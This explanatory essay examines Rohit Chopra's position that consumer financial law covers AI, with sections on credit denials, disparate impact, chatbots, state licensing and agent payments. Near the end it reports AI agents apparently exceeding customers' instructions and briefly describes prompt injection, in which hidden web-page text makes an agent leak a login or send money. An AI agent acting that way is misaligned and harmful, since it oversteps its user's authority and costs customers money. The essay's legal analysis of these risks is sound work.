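# Rohit Chopra's view that consumer financial law has no exemption for AI

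## What Chopra claimed, and the laws the claim rests on

Rohit Chopra directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from 2021 to 2025. The CFPB is the US federal agency that writes and enforces rules for consumer financial products. President Trump fired Chopra in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report, October 2024 – December 2025*. Chopra had earlier been a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices across most of the economy. Since July 2026, he has led California's Business and Consumer Services Agency.

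At the CFPB, Chopra held that firms must obey existing consumer financial law, meaning the statutes the CFPB administers and the rules under them, whatever technology they use, including artificial intelligence. He also distrusted programs that relieve individual firms of those duties in the name of innovation. These points needed arguing because companies sometimes behaved as though new technology exempted them from the law, as the CFPB complained in an August 2024 comment to the Treasury, and because the agency itself had spent several years offering individual firms relief.

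### The agency and its main statutes

Congress created the CFPB through the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 (CFPA), after the 2008 financial crisis. The agency writes regulations, examines firms, sues violators and handles complaints. It administers many statutes, but most of the dispute about AI concerns the CFPA and two older laws.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to creditors, such as banks, card issuers and finance companies. It forbids them to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to give rejected applicants the reasons in an adverse action notice. A creditor may also have to send one when it worsens the terms of an existing account. Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under ECOA, defines a credit transaction to include every part of an applicant's dealings with a creditor, from the information the creditor asks for to the way it collects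 the debt. A bank that used software to choose which struggling borrowers to offer a repayment plan would therefore be subject to ECOA, even though it was no longer deciding whether to lend.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers companies that assemble information about people and sell it for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance or housing. It also covers businesses that supply information for their reports or use them. The reporting companies, which include tenant-screening companies as well as the three big credit bureaus, must have reasonable procedures for making their reports as accurate as possible. At a June 2023 hearing, Chopra described tenants who lost the chance of a home because a screening company had matched them with someone else's record (transcript in House Committee on Financial Services, *The Semi-Annual Report of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection*,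 2023). This was more likely to happen to people with common surnames.

The CFPA, which also created the CFPB, has the widest reach. It bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by companies that offer consumer financial products and by their service providers. Chopra told the House committee that the test for "abusive", the disputed term, has two main branches: materially interfering with a consumer's ability to navigate a product, and taking unreasonable advantage of the consumer. In an April 2023 press release, the CFPB gave examples involving AI, such as using it to obscure important features of a product or to exploit gaps in customers' understanding.

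Andy Barr, the Kentucky Republican who opened the House hearing, asked whether a pop-up box or a long series of clicks would count as abusive. Chopra answered that neither would on its own. Barr objected that nobody could tell what the word meant, and Chopra replied that Congress had written it and the CFPB was trying to illustrate it. Barr's objection was fair, and it applies to AI too. Because the wording is so open, it can cover practices no one had thought of in 2010, but a bank also cannot tell from it exactly what its software may and may not do.

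### Why a statute that never mentions software covers it

These statutes govern the use of AI without mentioning it because their duties attach to a kind of company and to something the company does. Under ECOA, for example, a creditor that refuses credit must not have treated the applicant worse on a forbidden ground, and it must give accurate reasons. These duties are the same whether the creditor reached the refusal through a loan officer, a printed scorecard or a neural network. The neural network would fall outside the statute only if Congress had written an exception, and it wrote none.

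At the House hearing, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked Chopra how the CFPB would look at AI that keeps learning and evolving. Chopra replied that a lender must still be able to give the reasons for an adverse decision. If the model changes so constantly that the lender cannot do this, the lender is not complying, because "there is not a generative AI exemption in our consumer protection laws". On this view, the firm that chose an opaque model bears the risk, and the applicant keeps the right to an explanation.

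Discrimination is less straightforward, because a model can pick up a pattern that no one at the lender intended or noticed, and it is then unclear what the lender did wrong. The CFPB argued in the Treasury comment that the decision to use an automated tool can itself be a policy that produces unlawful bias. It wrote that courts had accepted this in other contexts and that the same logic applies to ECOA. The support is thin. The comment cites one ruling, a September 2023 decision by a federal trial court in Illinois against the insurer State Farm, and the agency itself extended the reasoning to credit. The argument also depends on the CFPB's assumption that ECOA covers disparate impact, meaning unequal and unjustified effects of a neutral policy, without proof of intent.

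Lenders often buy their technology from other companies, which the CFPA can cover as service providers. The CFPB said in an August 2022 interpretive rule that digital marketers who help select a lender's prospective customers are typically service providers. If such a marketer uses an algorithm in a way that breaks consumer financial law, the agency can pursue both the marketer and the lender.

### How the claim widened during 2023

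Chopra's best-known statements on the subject come from 2023. Their wording broadened from civil rights law in April to consumer protection law in June and existing law in general by November.

In the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, issued on 25 April, the heads of the CFPB, the FTC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division declared that their existing powers cover automated systems in the same way as other practices. They traced the risk of bias to skewed data, models whose workings even the developer may not understand, and designers who misjudge the setting in which people will use a system. In *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*, Chopra said there is "no exemption in our nation's civil rights laws for new technologies" that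 discriminate unlawfully. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, used almost the same phrase that day about existing laws in general.

Chopra's evidence in those remarks included an analysis of 2 million mortgage applications, which found that algorithms were 80 percent more likely to deny Black families than white families with similar financial backgrounds. Mortgage companies objected that the researchers lacked some of the data that went into the algorithms. Chopra replied that the problem is that outsiders cannot see how lenders reach their decisions. That is a fair criticism of the secrecy, but it does not settle whether the missing data would have explained the gap. The figure is therefore a better reason to inspect lenders' models than to conclude that the lenders broke the law.

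Two congressional hearings followed in June. Chopra (2023), in *Prepared Statement of Rohit Chopra*, told the Senate banking committee that the CFPB was guarding against algorithmic bias in credit markets and working to make data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, respect long-standing laws. At the House hearing the next day, Chopra had his exchange with Foster and also took questions from Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican, who asked whether firms could disregard the CFPB's guidance. Chopra eventually agreed that guidance creates no obligations and that only statutes and regulations do. The April joint statement had ended with a similar disclaimer.

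Chopra's statements about AI, whether in speeches or advisory opinions, therefore added nothing to the law. Lenders had the duty he described only if ECOA already imposed it, and a court could find that it did not. A later director can withdraw the guidance without changing the statute, although firms may well expect less enforcement.

In November Chopra spoke in Washington to the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators from many countries. His speech, *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the Global Financial Innovation*, contains the line that people quote: "there is no 'fancy new technology' carveout to existing laws". He said he knew this to be true in the United States and in most, if not all, of the members' countries. His example was the duty to explain a credit denial, on which the CFPB had issued guidance two months earlier.

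A year later, Chopra also signed an enlarged version of the April statement, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). Officials from five more federal departments joined this version, including the Department of Labor and the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

### The argument in the Treasury comment

In the speeches, Chopra asserts the position more than he argues for it. The CFPB made the argument on 12 August 2024, in its reply to the Treasury Department's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which invited views on AI in financial services. Welch and Levi (2024), writing for the law firm Skadden in *CFPB Comments on AI Offer Insights for Consumer Finance Industry*, ranked the reply among the agency's most extensive comments on the subject.

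Seth Frotman, the CFPB's general counsel, and Erie Meyer, its chief technologist, signed the comment; Chopra did not. Both were also senior advisers to the director. They quote Chopra's "carveout" line and build on it. It seems safe to treat the comment as the agency's position under Chopra, but less safe to attribute every sentence to him.

Frotman and Meyer begin by saying that Congress told regulators to enforce existing rules on every technology, including those that sellers market as novel. But their endnote cites a House committee's staff report from July 2024, which is not law. The stronger ground is that the statutes govern conduct and have no exception for software.

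Frotman and Meyer also argue that if regulators let a lender skip the cost of compliance because its product is new, that lender gains an advantage that has nothing to do with price or quality, and its competitors have a reason to do the same. They borrow the label "Uber" model for the practice of providing a service first and waiting for the legal system to catch up. Enforcing the rules on everyone, they argue, makes evasion unprofitable, and firms then put their money into better products.

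In the comment, Frotman and Meyer then argue that clear rules common to all firms do more for innovation than special treatment for some. They draw on the CFPB's disappointing experience with sandboxes and no-action letters, under which it had relaxed requirements for individual firms or told them it did not intend to act against a product. They also draw on rulemaking that has little to do with AI. The CFPB had said that "buy now, pay later" lenders owe their customers key credit card protections, and had proposed that the largest banks make the same disclosures on overdraft loans that competing lenders make on their loans. Frotman and Meyer treat AI as another case of the principle that products that do the same job should carry the same duties, and think it needs no theory of its own.

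What follows for a company is blunt: if it cannot manage a technology lawfully, it should not use it.

Two parts of this argument are claims about what the law requires: regulators must enforce it on AI, and a firm must give up a tool it cannot use lawfully. Frotman and Meyer's claim about innovation is about how companies behave. They support it with reasoning about incentives and the agency's own experience, but they give no figures. Someone who believes that strict enforcement keeps useful products off the market would have a reason to ask Congress for an exemption, but would still have to accept that a lender using AI must comply with ECOA today.

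### How far the claim goes

The fact that AI is not exempt from existing law doesn't imply that existing law reaches most of the harm AI can do, or that existing law is enough. Similarly, speed limits apply to electric cars, but it doesn't follow that they deal with most of the dangers of electric cars, let alone that the batteries need no rules of their own.

Chopra clearly held that AI is not exempt from consumer financial law. He and the CFPB addressed how much harm existing law covers separately for each use: credit models, advertising, home valuations, customer service and fraud screening. Each of these uses involves a company that the CFPB can hold to a duty it already owed. Criminals who use cloned voices present a different problem. Chopra warned the House committee that a scammer's call can now sound like one from a relative, but the remedies he discussed there, financial education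 and a better national system for verifying identity, do not involve applying ECOA, FCRA or the CFPA.

In ITIF's *US Law Enforcement Agencies Should Not Disproportionately Focus Their Authorities on AI* (2023), the policy analyst Hodan Omaar took the April joint statement to mean that AI requires no new discrimination laws, and agreed. The statement said only that the four agencies' existing powers apply to AI, and left open whether those powers suffice. Omaar also urged the agencies to police human and automated decisions equally. Chopra's principle supports this, since a law that applies to software in the same way as to people is no stricter on software.

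Chopra's statements in 2023 suggest that he did not think existing law was enough. In April he said generative AI raised the question of "whether we are ready" for harms ranging from consumer fraud to privacy to fair competition. In June Foster asked about laws that would make machines identify themselves, and Chopra agreed that people should at least know whether they are talking to a human. He also told Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, that the approach Congress took to personal data some 50 years ago in FCRA "has to be modernized for the age of Big Tech", and said he hoped the committee would take up privacy and data brokers. In the "carveout" speech itself, he said many new approaches may be necessary, and a few paragraphs later he listed fraud and manipulation, financial stability and privacy among the issues that "may challenge our current regulatory, supervisory, and legal capacities".

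Some of the changes Chopra wanted did not require Congress, because the CFPB can write new regulations under old statutes. By April 2024 it was considering one under FCRA to stop data brokers from misusing personal data. Other changes concerned government policy more than law. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the FinRegLab AI Conference* dates from after the CFPB finished its October 2024 open banking rule, which lets consumers share their financial records with competing lenders. The speech has one sentence on the need for existing uses of AI to comply with the law. In it, Chopra also criticized the country's dependence on credit scores from the company FICO, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage giants that buy loans from lenders, had entrenched by requiring them. He suggested that regulators and industry work toward an open-source AI model that any lender could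 use to score borrowers, with its key inputs public and its costs shared.

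## AI in credit decisions and fraud scores

ECOA gives rejected applicants the right to know why they were rejected, but a complex model can make that right hard to honor. Regulation B requires the lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular*, from Bankers Compliance, quotes two explanations that the regulation rules out: that the decision followed the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

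### The reasons for a denial

The CFPB applied this duty to AI in two circulars, in which it explained its reading of the law to the agencies that enforce it. In the first, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. They cannot excuse themselves by saying that their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", in the circular's words, as quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *Complex Lending Algorithms Cannot Excuse Failure to Provide Specific Principal Reasons* (2022). Another law firm, Cooley, told clients in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense.

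In September 2023, a second circular from the CFPB (2023) addressed the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample notices, which includes entries such as insufficient income. Lenders that use AI cannot rely on the checklist if its entries do not accurately and specifically describe why they acted, since a model may have used data that the form's drafters never considered.

In Chopra's example, a card company tracks how its customers spend and cuts one cardholder's credit line as a result. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would be true, but every cardholder has one, so it wouldn't show whether the company had made a mistake or what the cardholder could do differently. A compliant notice would name the behavior, for instance that the cardholder had taken three cash advances in two months, or had started shopping at a type of business that the model links to missed payments. Disclosing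 the second reason might embarrass a lender, which is arguably a good reason to require it.

With an old-fashioned scorecard, it is easy to find the behavior to name. Each item adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, so the lender can list the items that cost the applicant most. This gets harder when the effect of one variable depends on another. Take an invented model with two variables, which cuts a cardholder's limit if the score falls below 60:

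| Cardholder's record | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 80 |
| Cash advances only | 70 |
| High balance only | 75 |
| Both | 40 |

A cardholder with both a high balance and cash advances has lost 40 points. If the lender starts from a clean record and adds the cash advances first, they lower the score by 10 points and the high balance then lowers it by 30, so the balance looks like the main reason. In the opposite order, the balance lowers the score by 5 points and the cash advances lower it by 35. A common solution from game theory, called Shapley values, is to average each factor's effect over all possible orders. Here that attributes 22.5 points to the cash advances and 17.5 to the balance.

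Twenty variables produce over a million combinations to score, so in practice software estimates the averages. The result also depends on whom the lender compares the cardholder with. The top reasons can differ depending on whether the comparison is with a spotless customer or a typical one, which gives a lender some room to pick the method whose reasons sound best.

An honest notice is still possible. In the example, either problem alone would have left the limit intact, so the lender should list both. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) reproduces the CFPB's answer to the difficulty, which was that "law-abiding financial companies have long used advanced computational methods" and have managed to explain their decisions. A record of explaining simpler models is weak evidence that lenders can explain the newest ones. But the U.S. Chamber of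 Commerce (2024), a business lobby, was also optimistic, telling the Treasury that techniques for explaining models had improved significantly and that many financial institutions automatically build explainability into theirs.

The Chamber objected that too much explanation can reduce privacy. If a rule made lenders disclose details of their training data or type of algorithm, attackers would find it easier to copy the model. The CFPB was enforcing a much narrower duty. A lender must tell the applicant the main reasons for one decision, which it can do without describing its training data.

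### Discrimination that nobody intended

A lender can give accurate reasons for its decisions and still use a discriminatory model. Treating an applicant worse because of race is disparate treatment, and nobody disputes that ECOA bans it. Disparate impact is the harder problem with AI, since a model that doesn't use race as an input can still reject one group far more often than another.

Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B contained a test for neutral practices that have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The CFPB describes the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that deleted it. Such a practice could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. Lawyers call a practice that would meet that need with a smaller disparity a less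 discriminatory alternative.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. The lender shows that the model meets a legitimate need, predicting who will repay. Someone then retrains the model without one variable, such as how long an applicant has lived at their current address. The new model approves 50 percent of Black applicants and still approves 60 percent of white applicants, while the default rate rises from 3.0 to 3.1 percent. Whether the lender has to switch depends on whether the new model does the job "as well".

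Complex models tend to have many such alternatives. Developers who train a model repeatedly, with slightly different settings or variables, often get several versions that predict about equally well but reject different people. Software can search large numbers of these versions.

In the Treasury comment, the CFPB said it expected lenders to test regularly for both kinds of discrimination, search for less discriminatory alternatives by hand or automatically, and use the ones they found. If there was evidence of disparities, its examiners would check whether the lender had searched for alternatives. The agency was also exploring automated "debiasing", which could generate alternatives to a lender's model.

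Welch and Levi noticed that this left lenders with two unanswered questions. The first was how to decide whether an alternative still serves the lender's business interest. The lender in the example could not know whether 0.1 percentage points of extra defaults was too much. The second was whether debiasing is itself risky. Some methods use applicants' race during training to shrink the gap, so a lender that uses them might commit disparate treatment while trying to avoid disparate impact. In the comment, the CFPB said only that it would keep exploring, but it owed lenders a fuller answer because it had told them to adopt alternatives.

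The mortgage figure that Chopra cited in April 2023 is relevant only to the start of this test. The 80 percent is relative, so if lenders turned down 10 of every 100 white families, they turned down 18 of every 100 Black families with similar finances. The figure measures a gap in outcomes but does not show which variable caused it or that a fairer model was available.

The missing data that the mortgage companies cite matter if they predict repayment and differ on average between the two groups. Part of the gap would then reflect a legitimate business need. But the lenders would still have to address whether another model could meet that need with a smaller gap. CFPB examiners can find this out more easily than outside researchers because they can ask a lender for its data and test its model directly.

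### Fraud scores

Lenders reject some applicants before considering whether they would repay, because a vendor's software has flagged them as likely fraudsters. These vendors give each consumer a risk score and often advertise their use of machine learning. In the Treasury comment, the CFPB said that FCRA typically applies to them, because lenders who use a fraud score to help decide who gets a financial product are using it to assess creditworthiness. On this reasoning, a firm that compiles and sells such information does much the same job as a credit bureau, so it would owe the same care over accuracy, and consumers could dispute its errors.

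A vendor could reply that its score estimates whether applicants are who they claim to be, not whether they will repay. The CFPB cited no court decision against that argument, and the word "typically" allows for exceptions. The agency said that the CFPA applies to fraud screening for consumer financial products whether or not FCRA does, and that ECOA also applies in appropriate circumstances. It added that fighting fraud is never an excuse for breaking the law, and cited Chopra's remarks on its 2023 action against Citi for discriminating against Armenian Americans.

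### Guidance and its withdrawal

The Chamber and the CFPB both sent comments to the Treasury on 12 August 2024, and they agreed on much. The Chamber wrote that existing rules already cover AI and that fraud is illegal whether a person or a model commits it. It cited the CFPB's September 2023 circular for ECOA's ban on discrimination. But it saw no gaps in the existing rules and opposed adding to them. It argued that new regulations or guidance aimed at AI would probably discourage firms from using it, and that consumers would lose benefits such as credit for people with little or no credit history. It said a regulator that wanted to act should first identify a problem, explain why existing rules do not deal with it, and give the public a chance to comment.

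The CFPB issued its circulars as guidance, without the formal rulemaking that the law requires for new obligations. The agency said the circulars created no new obligations and only explained what ECOA and Regulation B already required. But a lender that expects a CFPB examination will probably treat the agency's reading as a rule. The objection that the CFPB should have used rulemaking is stronger for the search for less discriminatory alternatives, where the agency left the standard vague, than for the duty to give specific reasons, which is in Regulation B.

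In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB adopted the complaint. On 12 May it withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents (Federal Register, 2025). The others included its interpretive rule on digital marketers and an advisory opinion about worsening the terms of existing credit, as happens to the cardholder in Chopra's example. Cooley, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents in Shift From Nonbinding Policymaking*, described the move as a shift away from "regulation by guidance".

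The CFPB said that it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back its enforcement anyway. It also said that much of its past guidance had departed from the statutes, but it did not accuse either circular of misreading ECOA. It left open reissuing some of the documents.

The duty to give reasons still applies even though the CFPB withdrew the circulars. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, its page on Regulation B, still lists adverse action notices among the topics covered. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)) advised consumers' lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn guidance in court. A card company that gives "purchasing history" as its reason could therefore still lose a lawsuit. But the cardholder would have to persuade a judge without the agency's current backing, and the CFPB has said it will not prioritize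 pursuing firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

### The end of the effects test

The CFPB went further on disparate impact by changing the regulation itself. It proposed the change in November 2025, after an executive order required agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. The new text took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact.

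The CFPB based its case on the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other grounds. The Fair Housing Act also forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on such grounds. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the housing law covers disparate impact, treating that phrase as central because it concerns the results of an action. ECOA has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original Regulation B, had relied solely on ECOA's legislative history, including a 1976 report in which a Senate committee invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

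Opponents had a good reply in the same 2015 decision, which also found disparate-impact liability in a section of the housing law, on real estate transactions, that lacks the crucial phrase. The CFPB answered that this section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without such liability, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. By its own count, two federal appeals courts had found that ECOA covers disparate impact and two more had assumed so, but it thought none of them had analyzed the text properly. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. The CFPB's assumption in the Treasury comment was therefore open to challenge even in 2024, although nearly 50 years of regulation supported it.

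Many commenters warned that disparate-impact liability is especially important for AI because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that a lender still breaks the law if it uses a neutral factor as a proxy or pretext for discrimination. It also worried that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and make it harder to use AI to expand access to credit. It said that, in any event, Congress had chosen the limit.

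The reply about proxies does not help in the ordinary case. In the earlier example, the training process used time at an address because it helped to predict repayment, and nobody at the lender chose it as a stand-in for race. Under the amended regulation, the lender does not have to look for the model that approves 50 percent of Black applicants, or use it if someone finds it.

Looking for it might even carry some risk. The new commentary prohibits neutral criteria that function as proxies if a lender designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on a protected ground. A lender that picks its variables to approve more Black applicants could reasonably worry that this counts as "advantaging." Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate the demographic makeup of their applicants to check their compliance. The agency declined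 to put this in the regulation, so lenders have even less guidance on the question that Welch and Levi raised in 2024.

The amended regulation contains no exemption for AI, so it satisfies Chopra's principle. But when the CFPB loosens the rules for loan officers, the looser rules also apply to software. Lenders that use complex models may well benefit the most, since a model with hundreds of variables can easily produce an unintended racial gap.

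Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so a gap like the one in Chopra's mortgage figure could support a federal case, but a similar gap in credit card approvals could not, on the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Some state laws do allow such claims. There will also be less evidence about small business loans, because on 1 May 2026 the CFPB removed prices and reasons for denial from the data it requires those lenders to report.

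On 27 May, four organizations sued to overturn the April rule. In their complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and the courts. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and both sides will file briefs until 12 January 2027 under the court's timetable. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. Lenders must follow the amended regulation unless a court sets it aside.

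## AI that talks to customers or acts for them

A bank's chatbot may be all that a customer can reach when a payment goes missing, though it rarely decides whether someone gets a loan. The CFPB's June 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* draws on a market review and on complaints customers sent to the agency.

All ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots by then, and about 98 million people had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022. The CFPB called this 37 percent of the population, but it is closer to 37 percent of adults. Chopra said banks wanted to cut costs, according to ACA International (2023), a debt collectors' trade association. The CFPB put the savings at $8 billion a year, but that figure comes from a 2017 forecast. Most of the chatbots were simple and offered a menu or reacted to keywords. A few banks had begun to use large language models, which compose a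 new answer each time.

The complaints are mostly about disputes and chats that leave customers without help. A keyword bot may not recognize a payment dispute unless the customer uses the right words, and may just repeat the record the customer says is wrong. One person with a card payment due that day made no progress with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Another received a demand for a debt they said they did not owe, and the chat kept telling them to log in to an account they did not have.

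These complaints show what can go wrong, but the CFPB didn't say how many there were, so it is unclear how often it happens. Its first example of a failed dispute may not involve a bot, since the customer describes dealing with three "agents". As evidence that chatbots give wrong answers, the CFPB relied on tests of general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard rather than banks' own systems, and those early 2023 models are now out of date.

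The privacy risk depends less on how good the model is. Customers type personal details into a chat to prove who they are, and thieves can steal the log. In 2018, hackers attacked Ticketmaster UK through the company that supplied its chatbot. The breach affected 9.4 million people and exposed the details of 60,000 payment cards.

### What a bank owes a customer who is talking to a bot

The CFPB wrote in a report that chatbots, like the processes they replace, must comply with consumer financial law. It added in a note that the report did not interpret any statute, so the duties have to come from a source other than the report.

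The rules for disputed payments come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 (EFTA), which covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from consumers' accounts, and from Regulation E, the CFPB's rule under it. A customer has 60 days from the statement to report an error, orally or in writing. The bank then generally has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the money in the meantime. It may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, but it then needs reasonable procedures for directing customers there if they report an error another way. If a customer types "I didn't make this payment", the chatbot replies with the account balance, and the bank has no other way of catching the message, the bank has probably broken the rule.

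The CFPA covers wrong answers from chatbots. If a chatbot tells a customer that a transfer is free and the bank then charges for it, the bank may have deceived the customer. The bank could not excuse this by saying that no employee wrote the sentence, because deception does not require intent. The CFPA also requires large banks to respond in good time when customers ask for information about their accounts. A bank that protects its chat logs poorly may breach its duty to keep customers' information safe.

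Poor service alone breaks none of these rules, and consumer financial law gives customers no general right to speak to a human. A customer stuck in a chatbot loop could argue that the bank's conduct is abusive. But Chopra had told the House committee that a long series of clicks would not be abusive on its own, and a tedious chatbot is not obviously worse.

### From federal statutes to state licenses

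In California, Chopra has also applied his argument to professional licensing law. His agency brings together dozens of departments and boards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom swears in Rohit Chopra as Secretary* (2026). They include the Department of Real Estate, the Department of Consumer Affairs, whose boards license doctors and many other professionals, and the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI). Chopra (2026) wrote on 31 August in *Ensuring New Technologies Benefit All Californians* that the agency would examine whether some uses of new technology "may violate prohibitions on unlicensed practice of medicine or another profession". Orrick told its financial clients in *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026) that the inquiry would extend to their sector.

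At an event in New York on 16 November, Chopra said that licensing requirements in fields such as medicine and banking still apply when a business uses AI. "There is no AI exception," he said, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026).

Under ECOA, a lender whose model gives bad reasons can comply by fixing the model. A licensing statute, by contrast, forbids an activity to everyone except the people or firms the state has approved, and the state approves doctors, not software. The owner of an unlicensed medical chatbot therefore cannot make it lawful by making it more accurate. The owner needs a licensed doctor to take responsibility, or must show that the chatbot is not practicing medicine.

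A court would probably focus mainly on whether the chatbot is practicing medicine. A chatbot that lists common causes of headaches resembles a medical handbook, while one that tells a particular patient that she has migraine and should take a certain drug resembles a doctor. Chopra's principle does not settle where the practice of medicine begins between these two cases, and his careful use of "may" in his August post suggests that he knows this.

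A company whose AI agent takes a customer's money and passes it on may need a California license to transmit money. If the agent only gives instructions to the customer's own bank, the company has a better argument that it doesn't need one.

The agency coordinates its departments, which hold most of the legal powers. DFPI licenses lenders, debt collectors and money transmitters and supervises state-chartered banks. Under a 2020 state law modeled partly on the CFPA, it can also order many financial companies to stop unfair, deceptive or abusive practices and can seek refunds and penalties. The CFPA itself lets state regulators sue companies that operate under state law for violating it. DFPI could therefore bring a case over a lender's misleading chatbot even if the CFPB did nothing. The CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance and cut back enforcement.

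State regulators mostly can't supervise national banks, which hold federal charters and need no California banking license. This is a large gap, because national banks include JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and others whose chatbots have the most users.

Chopra said in New York that the agency was considering going to court. Reuters named no company or specific violation, and the agency does not appear to have filed a case over AI. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is independent of Chopra's agency, sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta also called the company a public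 nuisance. Public nuisance is a very old legal claim, so the suit applies existing law to AI, as Chopra's approach does, but it does not involve licenses. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes how attorneys general in other states have also used consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws against AI products.

### When an agent pays the wrong party

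An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by itself, such as logging in to a bank account and paying a bill. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October 2026 that the bank would not let just any outside agent into customers' accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Other large banks are also restricting agents (Abdullahi, 2026, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*). Axios reported that some agents seemed to have gone beyond their customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*).

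EFTA was written for debit cards and cash machines, but it addresses at least the simplest case. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes Regulation E, which defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the account's "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. An access device can be a card, a PIN or any other means of initiating a transfer, so a bank login probably counts.

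Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay her plumber's invoice for $1,200, but the agent pays a business with a similar name instead. Under Regulation E, the transfer counts as authorized because she furnished the login, even though she never approved a payment to that business and still owes her plumber. In an example from the regulation's official commentary, a customer is fully liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents.

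The result is very different from theft, for which the law caps the customer's loss:

| How the $1,200 leaves the account | Customer loses | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses her stolen debit card, and she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it | $50 | $1,150 |
| A thief uses the card, and she reports the theft later, but within 60 days of the statement | Up to $500 | At least $700 |
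| Her agent pays the wrong business | $1,200 | Nothing |
| Her agent pays it after she has told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers | Nothing, if she reports it in time | $1,200 |

She could argue that software is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organization, but this would probably fail. Either the company behind the agent is the person she gave the login to, or the agent is merely her tool and she initiated the payment herself, and in both cases the transfer is authorized.

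The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out that Regulation E also lets customers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, and warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes. The bank in the example would reply that the transfer was not "incorrect" because the bank followed its instructions exactly. That seems the better reading, but the regulation does not define the word and a court could disagree.

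Goodwin regards the division of losses between customers and banks as largely settled. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, says that Regulation E provides no clear framework for disputes about agents, and the Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby for retail banks, says it is uncertain how EFTA applies. Goodwin is right about the plumber's invoice. The others have a stronger point when the customer never hands over a login, or when a third party interferes. In an attack called prompt injection, hidden text in a web page tricks an agent. If the text makes the agent reveal the login and a thief uses it, the case looks like ordinary theft, because the customer did not furnish the login to the thief. If the text makes the agent send the money itself, the case looks more like the plumber's invoice. It would be odd for $1,150 to depend on this difference, but the statute gives no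 obvious way to avoid that.

EFTA also leaves open whether the customer can recover her $1,200 from the agent's provider. Goodwin says courts will have to apply common-law principles case by case, looking at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records survive. It gives the example of an agent that books a flight within the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. If the provider advertised that its agent checks whom it is paying, and the agent does not, the CFPA's ban on deception might also help the plumber's customer. If she can find the business that was wrongly paid, she can also ask it for her money back.

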